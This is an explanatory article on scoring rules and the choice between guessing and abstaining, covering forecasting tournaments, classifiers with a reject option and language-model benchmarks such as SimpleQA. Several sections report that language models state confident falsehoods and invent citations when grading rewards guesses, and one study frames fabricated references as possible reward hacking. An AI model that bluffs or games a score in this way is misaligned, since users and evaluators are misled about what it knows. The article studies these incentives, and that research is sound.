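# Scoring rules and the choice between abstaining and guessing

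## The choice between answering and saying "I don't know"

A scoring rule is a formula that turns an answer and the true outcome into a number. Schools use scoring rules to mark exams, forecasting platforms to rank their members, and AI developers to compare models. Whoever picks the rule also decides, often without meaning to, what people should do when they don't know the answer. A blind guess can only help under some rules, while others penalize wrong answers so heavily that people who are unsure do better not to answer. The problem comes up in probability forecasting, machine learning and, more recently, the testing of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

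A forecaster asked for the birthday of a stranger they know nothing about has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right date, ignoring leap years. They could name a date anyway, give a probability of about 25% that the birthday is in autumn, or skip the question and work on another.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of labels. Here the labels would be the 365 dates, and the input might be a photograph. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar case with pets. A photo of a dog holds no clue to the dog's birthday, so an algorithm trained on such photos would keep making errors however advanced it was. An ordinary classifier still returns a date, though it may attach a low confidence score as a hedge. A classifier with a "reject option" can instead return no date and pass the photo to a person.

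In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model could have abstained by answering "I don't know" or hedged correctly by answering "Sometime in autumn".

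### Abstention, coverage, accuracy and the other terms

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or a blank. Test designers classify hedged replies differently, so two tests can report different abstention rates for identical replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. If the question asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" is not attempted when the birthday is in October but incorrect when it is in May. A reply that names the right person but adds a wrong one with "I am not totally sure" is also incorrect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition,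 counting as an abstention any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses doubt or answers only part of the question.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose Ana takes a 100-question quiz. She answers 60 questions, 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and leaves 40 blank.

Her *coverage*, the share of questions she answered, is 60%. Her *accuracy*, the share of all questions she got right, is 45%. Of the questions she answered, she got 75% right, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted". Writers on classifiers often call this last figure accuracy, so anyone comparing results across fields has to check the denominator.

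*Binary grading* gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an abstention. Under it, Ana earns 45 points for her correct answers and none for her 15 errors or 40 blanks. Dividing her points by the number of questions gives her accuracy, so a test that reports only accuracy is using binary grading.

An *expected score* is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Under binary grading, a guess at the stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 × 1 + 364/365 × 0, or about 0.0027, while an abstention has an expected score of 0. The difference is small for one stranger, but over a thousand strangers a guesser can expect about 2.7 points more than someone who admits not knowing.

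The same calculation works for forecasts. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely. On one of the platform's scores, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. If the forecaster enters 99% instead, the expected score drops to −34. Scores on which an honest forecast has the best expected value are called proper scoring rules.

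*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Likewise, a calibrated chatbot is right on 75% of the answers it gives with a stated confidence of 75%. The models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence.

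Calibration matters to abstention because anyone deciding whether to answer must first judge how likely they are to be right. An overconfident answerer will answer too often even under a well-designed score. But calibration does not measure knowledge. Someone who assigns a probability of 1/365 to every date for every stranger's birthday is calibrated without knowing any of the birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give a more troubling case in the 2026 paper, where a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error.

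### Tournaments, classifiers and benchmarks

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers post a list of questions, and people can abstain by skipping any of them. A Metaculus tournament ranks people by the sum of scores that compare each of them with the other forecasters on the same question, and a question without a forecast adds zero. Other platforms have used average scores, which can let the choice of questions decide the ranking. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that a forecaster who wants a good average sometimes does better to skip a question even when they know the true probability exactly. For example, the best forecast for a fair coin toss is 50%, which scores poorly whichever way the coin lands.

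The questions people skip also carry information about their forecasting ability. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) observe in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that standard scores use only the forecasts people enter, not their choice of questions. Their statistical model of forecasting ability could use those choices because good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones.

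A classifier with a reject option returns either a label or a refusal for each case. Researchers were already studying such systems in 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021). The survey distinguishes two reasons to refuse. A case may be ambiguous, meaning that the program cannot recover the right label from the information it has, as when it must give a birthday from a photograph. Or the case may be unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken. In medical diagnosis, where a wrong label can do serious harm, a refusal sends the case to a human expert. This takes the expert's time, so a classifier that refuses nearly everything is of little use.

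Most language-model benchmarks report a single accuracy figure for a fixed set of questions. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in the 2026 paper and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, gives a model the same score for a faulty repair as for admitting that it could not find a repair. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields, uses binary accuracy as its main measure.

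An accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI published the full breakdown of SimpleQA results for two of its models. The table gives the published accuracy and error rates, and two columns calculated from them.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong answers, of all questions | Correct, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 48% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
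| o4-mini | 99% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran the comparison for the 2026 paper. This time o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while the newer model answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though few people with a factual question would prefer it on these numbers.

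### Two demands on a good score

A score should first of all make abstaining the best choice for an answerer who is too unsure. Binary grading doesn't do this, as the birthday example shows. The level of doubt at which abstaining should be best depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing a weight limit for an elevator. A designer can account for this difference in harm through an error penalty, the number of points that a wrong answer loses.

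The other requirement is that people should not gain by answering only easy questions. Raising a score this way, without getting better at any question, is called *cherry-picking*. A scoring rule that allows it can rank a cautious person above someone who knows more.

The share correct among answered questions meets the demand about abstention but fails the one about cherry-picking. Suppose Ana has answered 60 questions and got 45 right, for a score of 75%. If the next question is the stranger's birthday, guessing would lower her expected score to about 73.8%, while leaving it blank would keep her at 75%, so she does best to abstain, as she should. Ben takes the same quiz, answers only that Paris is the capital of France, and scores 100%. No result can beat that, and Ana could have matched it only by getting every answer right or by stopping early.

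The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right lowers Ana's expected share, so she should skip a question even when she is 70% sure of the answer. The higher her share so far, the fewer questions are worth answering. Ben, whose share is 100%, should answer only when he is certain.

Accuracy has the opposite fault. Leaving a question blank can never raise it, so cherry-picking is pointless and Ben's trick earns him 1%. But a blind guess can raise it, so someone who doesn't know the answer scores better on average by guessing than by leaving the question blank.

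Specialising is not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when a score makes choosing easier questions look like greater skill. Sempere and Lawsen quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help, and they concede that selective answering might direct effort to the right places. They object that people who commission forecasts need answers to particular questions and don't benefit from a forecaster's skill at finding easier ones. The same is true of a classifier in a clinic. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, its builders can improve its record on the cases it accepts by having it accept only the most certain ones, and the staff then have to deal with the rest.

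### How people and developers adapt to a score

People who know a scoring rule adjust to it, so a poor rule affects their behavior as well as the accuracy of the results. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. A poor rule can also affect forecasters who aren't trying to raise their scores. Sempere and Lawsen warn that users of a forecasting platform may treat its scores as feedback on their forecasting and learn the wrong lesson. Scores are also used to select people. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, draws its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of its public platform, so a flaw in the platform's score affects whom it selects.

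A scoring rule can influence a language model's behaviour even if the model is never given the rule, because its developers know it. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never states a falsehood, while Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher under binary grading. According to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, developers in effect optimise such scores at every stage, when they select data, architectures and algorithms. In one of that paper's experiments, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This safeguard made wrong answers rarer in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A team judged only on accuracy would have reason to drop it.

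The choice of score still changes which model ranks first. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), a knowledge benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a net score that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy, with 68%. On the net score, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 comes third with 46.

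It is harder to establish how far accuracy scores explain the falsehoods in today's chatbots than to show that such scores reward guessing. OpenAI grants that evaluations do not directly cause the falsehoods, but argues that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models from 2025 or earlier, both tuned for step-by-step reasoning, with versions that lacked this tuning. The tuned models abstained 24% less on average when a question had no proper answer, although their answers were more accurate elsewhere. The result fits the view that training for correct answers teaches models to guess, but it does not show that the score is the cause, because this kind of tuning changes much besides the incentive to answer.

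## Checking whether a grading scheme rewards guessing

A designer can see what a grading scheme rewards from three numbers: the points for a correct answer (a), for a wrong answer (b) and for an abstention (c). Suppose someone thinks their best answer has probability p of being right. Giving it earns p × a + (1 − p) × b points on average, and abstaining earns c. As long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, answering is the better choice whenever

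p > (c − b) / (a − b)

The right-hand side is the scheme's threshold. On an exam that gives 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for a blank, the threshold is (1 − 0) / (4 − 0), or 25%. A student who faces four options and can't rule any out has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so guessing and leaving a blank have the same expected score. If the student can rule out one option, the chance rises to 33% and guessing is better.

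Under binary grading the threshold is (0 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. In some schemes a wrong answer earns more than an abstention, which puts the threshold below zero, so even someone who is certain to be wrong scores higher by answering.

The three numbers have to come from the score used to rank the answerers. SimpleQA's grading, for example, counts abstentions separately from errors, but Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that people often use accuracy as its headline figure, contrary to the intentions of the test's creators. Ranking models by accuracy makes the threshold zero again.

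### Why abstaining is never optimal under binary grading

Kalai and colleagues prove the point about binary grading in general form as Observation 1. They start with a question and a finite set of plausible replies, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives 0 to every abstention and either 0 or 1 to every other reply, with at least one reply getting 1. The answerer knows the set of replies and which of them are abstentions, but not which ones earn the point, so the answerer's beliefs are a probability distribution over the graders that might be the real one.

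The proof takes three steps.

1. For each reply that is not an abstention, take the probability that it is correct, and add these probabilities up. Every possible grader accepts at least one of the replies, so the total is at least 1.
2. If there are n such replies, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/n or more, which is above zero. Its expected score under binary grading equals that probability.
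3. An abstention has an expected score of exactly zero, whatever the answerer believes. So at least one answer beats every abstention.

With the stranger's birthday, n is 365, so the best guess is worth at least 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial in their 2025 paper. It is short because it doesn't depend on how the answerer works, how much they know or how well calibrated they are.

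The result depends on a few assumptions, one of which is that some answer other than an abstention can earn the point. This assumption fails on tests that include unanswerable questions and mark "I don't know" as the right reply to them. Kalai and colleagues give an example from the Bias Benchmark for QA in which a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing. The question is who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

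The set of possible replies must also be finite. If the answer could be any real number, each guess might have a probability of zero, and guessing would only tie with abstaining. Answering must also take no effort. If writing down a date took effort equivalent to losing a hundredth of a point, abstaining would be better than guessing the birthday.

The 2025 version adds that the test-taker knows the grading is binary. An ordinary benchmark question doesn't include this information, though the model's developers know it. Observation 1 is therefore more useful for predicting what models developers would build to get a high score than for predicting how a given model will reply.

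### What ten leading benchmarks give for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues drew the ten benchmarks for their review from four leaderboards, reasoning that the field concentrates on relatively few tests. HELM Capabilities combines five existing benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six, with three appearing on both. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on their own benchmark.

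| Benchmark | Leaderboard | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM and Open LLM | The right option | None |
| GPQA | HELM and Open LLM | The right option | None |
| IFEval | HELM and Open LLM | Following the instructions in the prompt | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| WildBench | HELM | A rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |
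| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | The right option or an exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Open LLM | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | The right option | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | A software repair that passes the tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Its own | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |

WildBench consists of real conversations between users and chatbots, and a language model rates each reply. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 to replies that are fair but have flaws, such as factual errors or invented details. An "I don't know" doesn't solve the user's problem, so it could well score lower than a reply that contains a falsehood.

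Whether a grading scheme rewards guessing can depend on whether the rater spots falsehoods. Suppose a good reply earns 9, an abstention 4 and a reply with an unnoticed falsehood 5. The threshold is (4 − 5) / (9 − 5), or −25%, so a model should always answer. If the rater spots the falsehood and gives the reply 2, the threshold becomes (4 − 2) / (9 − 2), or about 29%, and a model should abstain if its chance of being right is lower. Kalai and colleagues judge WildBench by the wording of its instructions, not by ratings of actual abstentions, so they say only that it "may" encourage guessing.

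Careless grading can also push a binary benchmark's threshold below zero. Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam use language models to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the correct one, and such judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that these judges tend to favour longer replies and miss subtle errors. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. A model would then score higher on average by answering confidently than by abstaining, even if it had no chance of being right.

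The ten benchmarks are a small, deliberately chosen sample. HELM contains hundreds of tests, and some of them, such as the Bias Benchmark for QA on its safety leaderboard, allow "I don't know". But developers care about these ten. Google reported results on several of them when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, as OpenAI did for its own models, and Stanford's AI Index for 2025 included six.

The review also covers the leaderboards only as they stood in June 2025, when Kalai and colleagues consulted them, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year. In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted their co-author Santosh Vempala calling the problem "industry-wide". According to the article, tests almost always penalise a model for "I don't know" exactly as they do for a wrong answer. Vempala's opinion is informed, but he has a stake in the argument and gives no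 new count. Exceptions include the net score on AA-Omniscience and a similar one that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. To find out how a particular leaderboard treats abstentions today, a reader can look up its scoring rule and work out the threshold.

### How one instruction reversed a ranking

Kalai and colleagues reran the SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini, at first without mentioning scoring in the questions. They then repeated the test with an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

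| Model | Instruction about scoring | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The instruction turns o4-mini's accuracy lead of 4.6 percentage points into a 1.6-point lead for GPT-5-mini. Both differences are statistically significant (P < 0.01), though the second is only about 70 questions.

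o4-mini ranked higher at first because it guessed more readily. When both models answered nearly every question, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. If a test doesn't tell models how it is scored, its accuracy figures therefore reflect both a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess when unsure. To compare knowledge alone, a tester can tell every model to guess or require it to choose an answer.

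The figures also show roughly what GPT-5-mini gained by guessing. It answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions that it would have got wrong. It got 43% right among the questions it had originally chosen to answer.

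Accuracy gives the model no credit for this, but a small change in the scoring would. With a penalty of a tenth of a point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would have outscored o4-mini in the first run as well, with 13.9 points per 100 questions against 12.9.

### Whether benchmarks are the reason that models guess

Kalai and colleagues proved that binary grading makes guessing optimal, and they found in a review that nine of ten leading benchmarks used it in mid-2025. They also argue that such benchmarks are one reason language models still produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Neither the proof nor the review establishes this last claim, because developers might have other reasons for building models that guess, or might be unable to stop them from guessing.

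The argument depends on how developers choose methods. The consistency check in the four-model experiment showed that a method that reduces hallucinations can also lower accuracy, which would give developers a reason to leave it out. But the experiment did not show any developer doing so. Vempala, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kalai and colleagues, called that work "entirely theoretical" in a December 2025 talk.

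GPT-5-mini is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered and most leaderboards at the time gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also accept that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Developers must have been responding to something besides accuracy scores.

In Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, the researcher Velldal says the situation has improved over the past year mainly because models increasingly use internet searches and other tools. That part of the improvement doesn't depend on incentives, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it. Kalai and colleagues argue that search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since binary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing reliable.

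### Errors that begin in pretraining

Some hallucinations start in *pretraining*, which comes before any benchmark. In this stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces false statements even if the text contains none.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the same source as the training text and half of them errors picked at random. The model sorts the pile by its own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem then says that

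error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small if errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one. Its error rate in sorting is then 1/2, and the lower limit on its error rate in writing is close to 1. Facts that appear only once also cause errors. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

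On this account, benchmarks can at most explain why later training fails to remove the errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* similarly concludes that scoring amplifies a rate of hallucination that would exist anyway. Better scoring could therefore lead a model to say "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday, but it could not teach the model the date.

Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Vempala told Georgia Tech that hallucinations are inevitable because models learn from limited data, but the 2025 paper limits this claim to *base models*, which have had only pretraining.

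### What later training adds

*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding replies that people like. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied one kind of hallucination, references to works that do not exist, and found that the rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. If hallucinations were only left over from pretraining, post-training should have lowered this rate or left it unchanged.

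Naboulsi fixed the hypotheses and the 900 questions before running any model. The questions covered US court cases, scientific papers and medicine. A third of them called for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. The main results came from twelve versions of openly available models at different stages of training.

In one experiment, Naboulsi varied only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in their original base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer without citations did not have the same effect, so length alone doesn't explain the invented sources.

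This fits the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, but doesn't prove it. Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be steepest on the questions where inventing a source is most tempting, and it wasn't. A model that has learned to follow instructions might also produce citations on request, whether or not they are real. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the matter, and notes that Kalai and colleagues haven't separated the effects of a model's lack of knowledge from those of its incentives either.

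Even if the reward causes the guessing, it need not come from a benchmark. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the *reward model*, is trained to predict which one they will prefer. If people prefer a confident reply to "I don't know" and don't check whether it is true, the reward model will favour guessing too. Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

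A developer could therefore replace every accuracy benchmark and still train a model to bluff. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can presumably spot a familiar myth more easily than a false date of birth. The designer of a reward model can check it the same way as a benchmark, by comparing the score for a doubtful answer with the score for an abstention.

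### Whether models can tell when to abstain

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer continues a text with likely words. In their view, it has no representation of its own knowledge, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in the training text, not whether a statement is true. They argue that scoring might train it to produce the words "I don't know", but only as one more pattern of text, with no means of detecting when they were appropriate.

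Their remedy, the Licensing Oracle, is an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments, this prevented all false answers. The result is good evidence for outside checks where someone has already collected the facts, but it doesn't show that a model can't avoid false answers without such checks.

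The SimpleQA figures are evidence against the stronger claim. If GPT-5-mini had no usable signal of whether its answers would be correct, it should have been about as accurate on the questions it skipped as on the ones it answered. It got about 9% of the skipped questions right and 43% of the answered ones. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models' internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were true. Such signals are far from perfect, since more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. But a signal only needs to be better than chance for a score that credits abstention to be useful.

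### Whether users want to hear "I don't know"

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," Xing says in a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. The story suggests that users would look for answers elsewhere if ChatGPT said "I don't know" too often. According to Science Norway, Xing estimates that a model that took its own confidence into account might begin about a third of its replies that way.

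If this is right, it is also a rival explanation of why models guess. Companies would want confident chatbots to keep their users, whatever the leaderboards rewarded, and new scoring rules would do little to change that. The motive is plausible, but the claim that users would leave is a prediction, and the objection includes no measurement of how many do. Guessing also carries a risk, because a user who gets a false answer may not notice at first but may still lose trust later.

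Kalai and colleagues consider errors worse than abstentions, and cite OpenAI's guidelines, under which it is better to admit uncertainty or ask for clarification than to reply confidently and risk being wrong. They also point out in the 2025 paper that a model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant or say that it is only guessing, instead of answering in full or refusing.

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 proposal also doesn't commit a model to a particular abstention rate. They want test questions to state how they will be scored, so that a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They concede that this is unlike everyday use, where people rarely say how sure they want a model to be. For ordinary conversations, a developer still has to decide how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model gives it, based on how much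 a wrong answer would harm the user.

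## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

Binary grading encourages guessing because a wrong answer costs nothing. The simplest remedy is to take away L points for a wrong answer, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × L points on average. With a = 1, b = −L and c = 0, the general formula for the threshold, (c − b) / (a − b), becomes

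t = L / (1 + L)

If the penalty L is 3 points, for instance, the threshold t is 3/4. Someone with a 3/4 chance of being right will, on average, get three of every four answers right, and the 3 points they earn cancel the 3 points they lose on the wrong one. A designer who wants a particular threshold can calculate the penalty from L = t / (1 − t).

The table gives the average score for an answer under four penalties.

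| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Answer 60% likely to be right | Answer 80% likely to be right | Answer 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues used these four penalties in their 2026 experiments. (In their 2025 paper, they mistakenly paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which gives a threshold of 67%.) The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%. A threshold of 95% needs a penalty of 19, and 99% needs a penalty of 99.

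Ana's score depends heavily on the penalty. She got 45 questions right and 15 wrong, so she scores 30 with a penalty of 1, zero with a penalty of 3 and −90 with a penalty of 9. Ben, who answered only one easy question and got it right, scores 1 whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 3 he beats her, which again looks like a reward for cherry-picking.

But Ana chose her answers without knowing the penalty. Suppose she was 90% sure of 30 answers, of which 27 were right, and 60% sure of the other 30, of which 18 were right. If she had known that she would lose 3 points for each mistake, she would have given only the first 30 and scored 27 − 9 = 18. Ben gains nothing by stopping early, because every further answer above the threshold would raise his expected total. A penalty therefore meets both requirements for a good score, as long as everyone gets the same questions and the score is the total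 over all of them.

### Paying for abstentions instead of charging for errors

To avoid negative marks, a designer can score wrong answers at 0 and give t points for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues chose this version for their experiments because they found its incentives easier to understand. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

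| Version, for a threshold of 75% | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Average gain from answering instead of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | (p − 0.75) / 0.25 |
| Credit for abstentions | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | p − 0.75 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | p − 0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the second row gives the third row, and dividing the third row by 0.25 gives the first. Neither step changes which choice has the higher average score, or which of two answerers scores higher on the same test.

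The versions do differ in how their results read. A model that never answers scores 0 with a penalty but 75% with abstention credit, which could be mistaken for a good score. The versions can also rank models differently when scores are averaged over several thresholds. Suppose that, with abstention credit, model A leads model B by 0.05 at a threshold of 50% and trails by 0.03 at 90%, so A is ahead on average. In the penalty version, the lead becomes 0.1 and the deficit 0.3, so B is ahead. Penalties give far more weight to the strictest threshold, and a designer who combines thresholds has to decide whether to weight them that way.

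People may also react differently to rules that are mathematically the same. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which participants read about hypothetical tests and said how certain they would need to be before answering. Their replies depended on how the rule was framed. Kalai and colleagues report that, in a small comparison, language models seemed to perform similarly under two wordings of the rule.

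### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

Engineers arrived at the same threshold while designing machines to read written characters. C. K. Chow published a rule for such machines in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for two classes. The machine calculates the probability of each class from what it has observed. It picks the more likely class if that class's probability is at least t, and otherwise rejects the case. The best value of t depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

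With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a threshold below 50% never leads to a rejection. A penalty of less than 1 point on a yes-or-no question therefore has no effect on a well-informed answerer.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold from 90% to 91%. Each case the machine newly rejects had a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong, so the machine makes 9 to 10 fewer errors for every 100 of these cases. By adding up such steps, the engineer can estimate the error rate at any threshold from the rejection counts, without knowing the true labels.

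A related result from Hellman and Raviv limits how many abstentions a threshold can cause. For example, a classifier might mislabel 5% of cases when it has to label all of them. At a threshold of 90%, it rejects only cases where its chance of error is above 10%. If it rejected more than half of all cases, those cases alone would put its original error rate above 5%. So it can reject at most 50% of cases at this threshold, and at most 20% at a threshold of 75%. A clinic could use this limit to check whether its doctors would have time for the rejected cases.

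All of this assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds gave better results on satellite-type images that combined data from several remote sensors. If a classifier is overconfident about one kind of land cover, for example, a higher threshold for that class can compensate. A test designer has no such remedy for overconfident answerers, who will lose points.

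Philosophers use the same threshold to ask how confident someone must be before believing a claim, with believing in place of answering and suspending judgement in place of abstaining. Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated accepting a claim as a gamble that risks error to gain what he called relief from agnosticism. In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), Kevin Dorst gives a true belief the value R, a false one −W and suspended judgement 0. Believing then has the higher expected value when the probability of the claim is above W / (R + W), which equals L / (1 + L) if R is 1 and W is L. Unlike a test-taker who must pick one answer, a person can hold several beliefs at once. If W were smaller than R, someone who thought a claim 50% likely would do best to believe both the claim and its denial. To rule this out, W must be at least as large as R.

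### Working out the threshold from costs

The right penalty depends on what a wrong answer costs the user and what it costs to get no answer. If both costs are measured against getting a correct answer, the threshold is

t = 1 − (cost of no answer / cost of a wrong answer)

and the penalty is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the cost of no answer, minus 1.

What an acronym stands for is a good example of a low-stakes question. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three invented an answer. Suppose someone who sees the acronym in an email would need 2 minutes to look it up if the chatbot abstained. If the chatbot answered wrongly, they would lose 3 minutes, because they would be confused for a minute before looking it up anyway. The threshold is then 1 − 2/3, or 33%, and the penalty is half a point, so a chatbot that is 40% sure should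 guess.

Suppose a technician needs an elevator's weight limit for a sign. If the chatbot abstains, the technician calls the manufacturer, which costs $20 in working time. A wrong limit costs $2,000 on average in damage, repairs and injuries. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 1 − 20/2,000, or 99%, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points. Even a chatbot that is 95% sure should abstain, because answering would cost $100 on average, five times the cost of the call.

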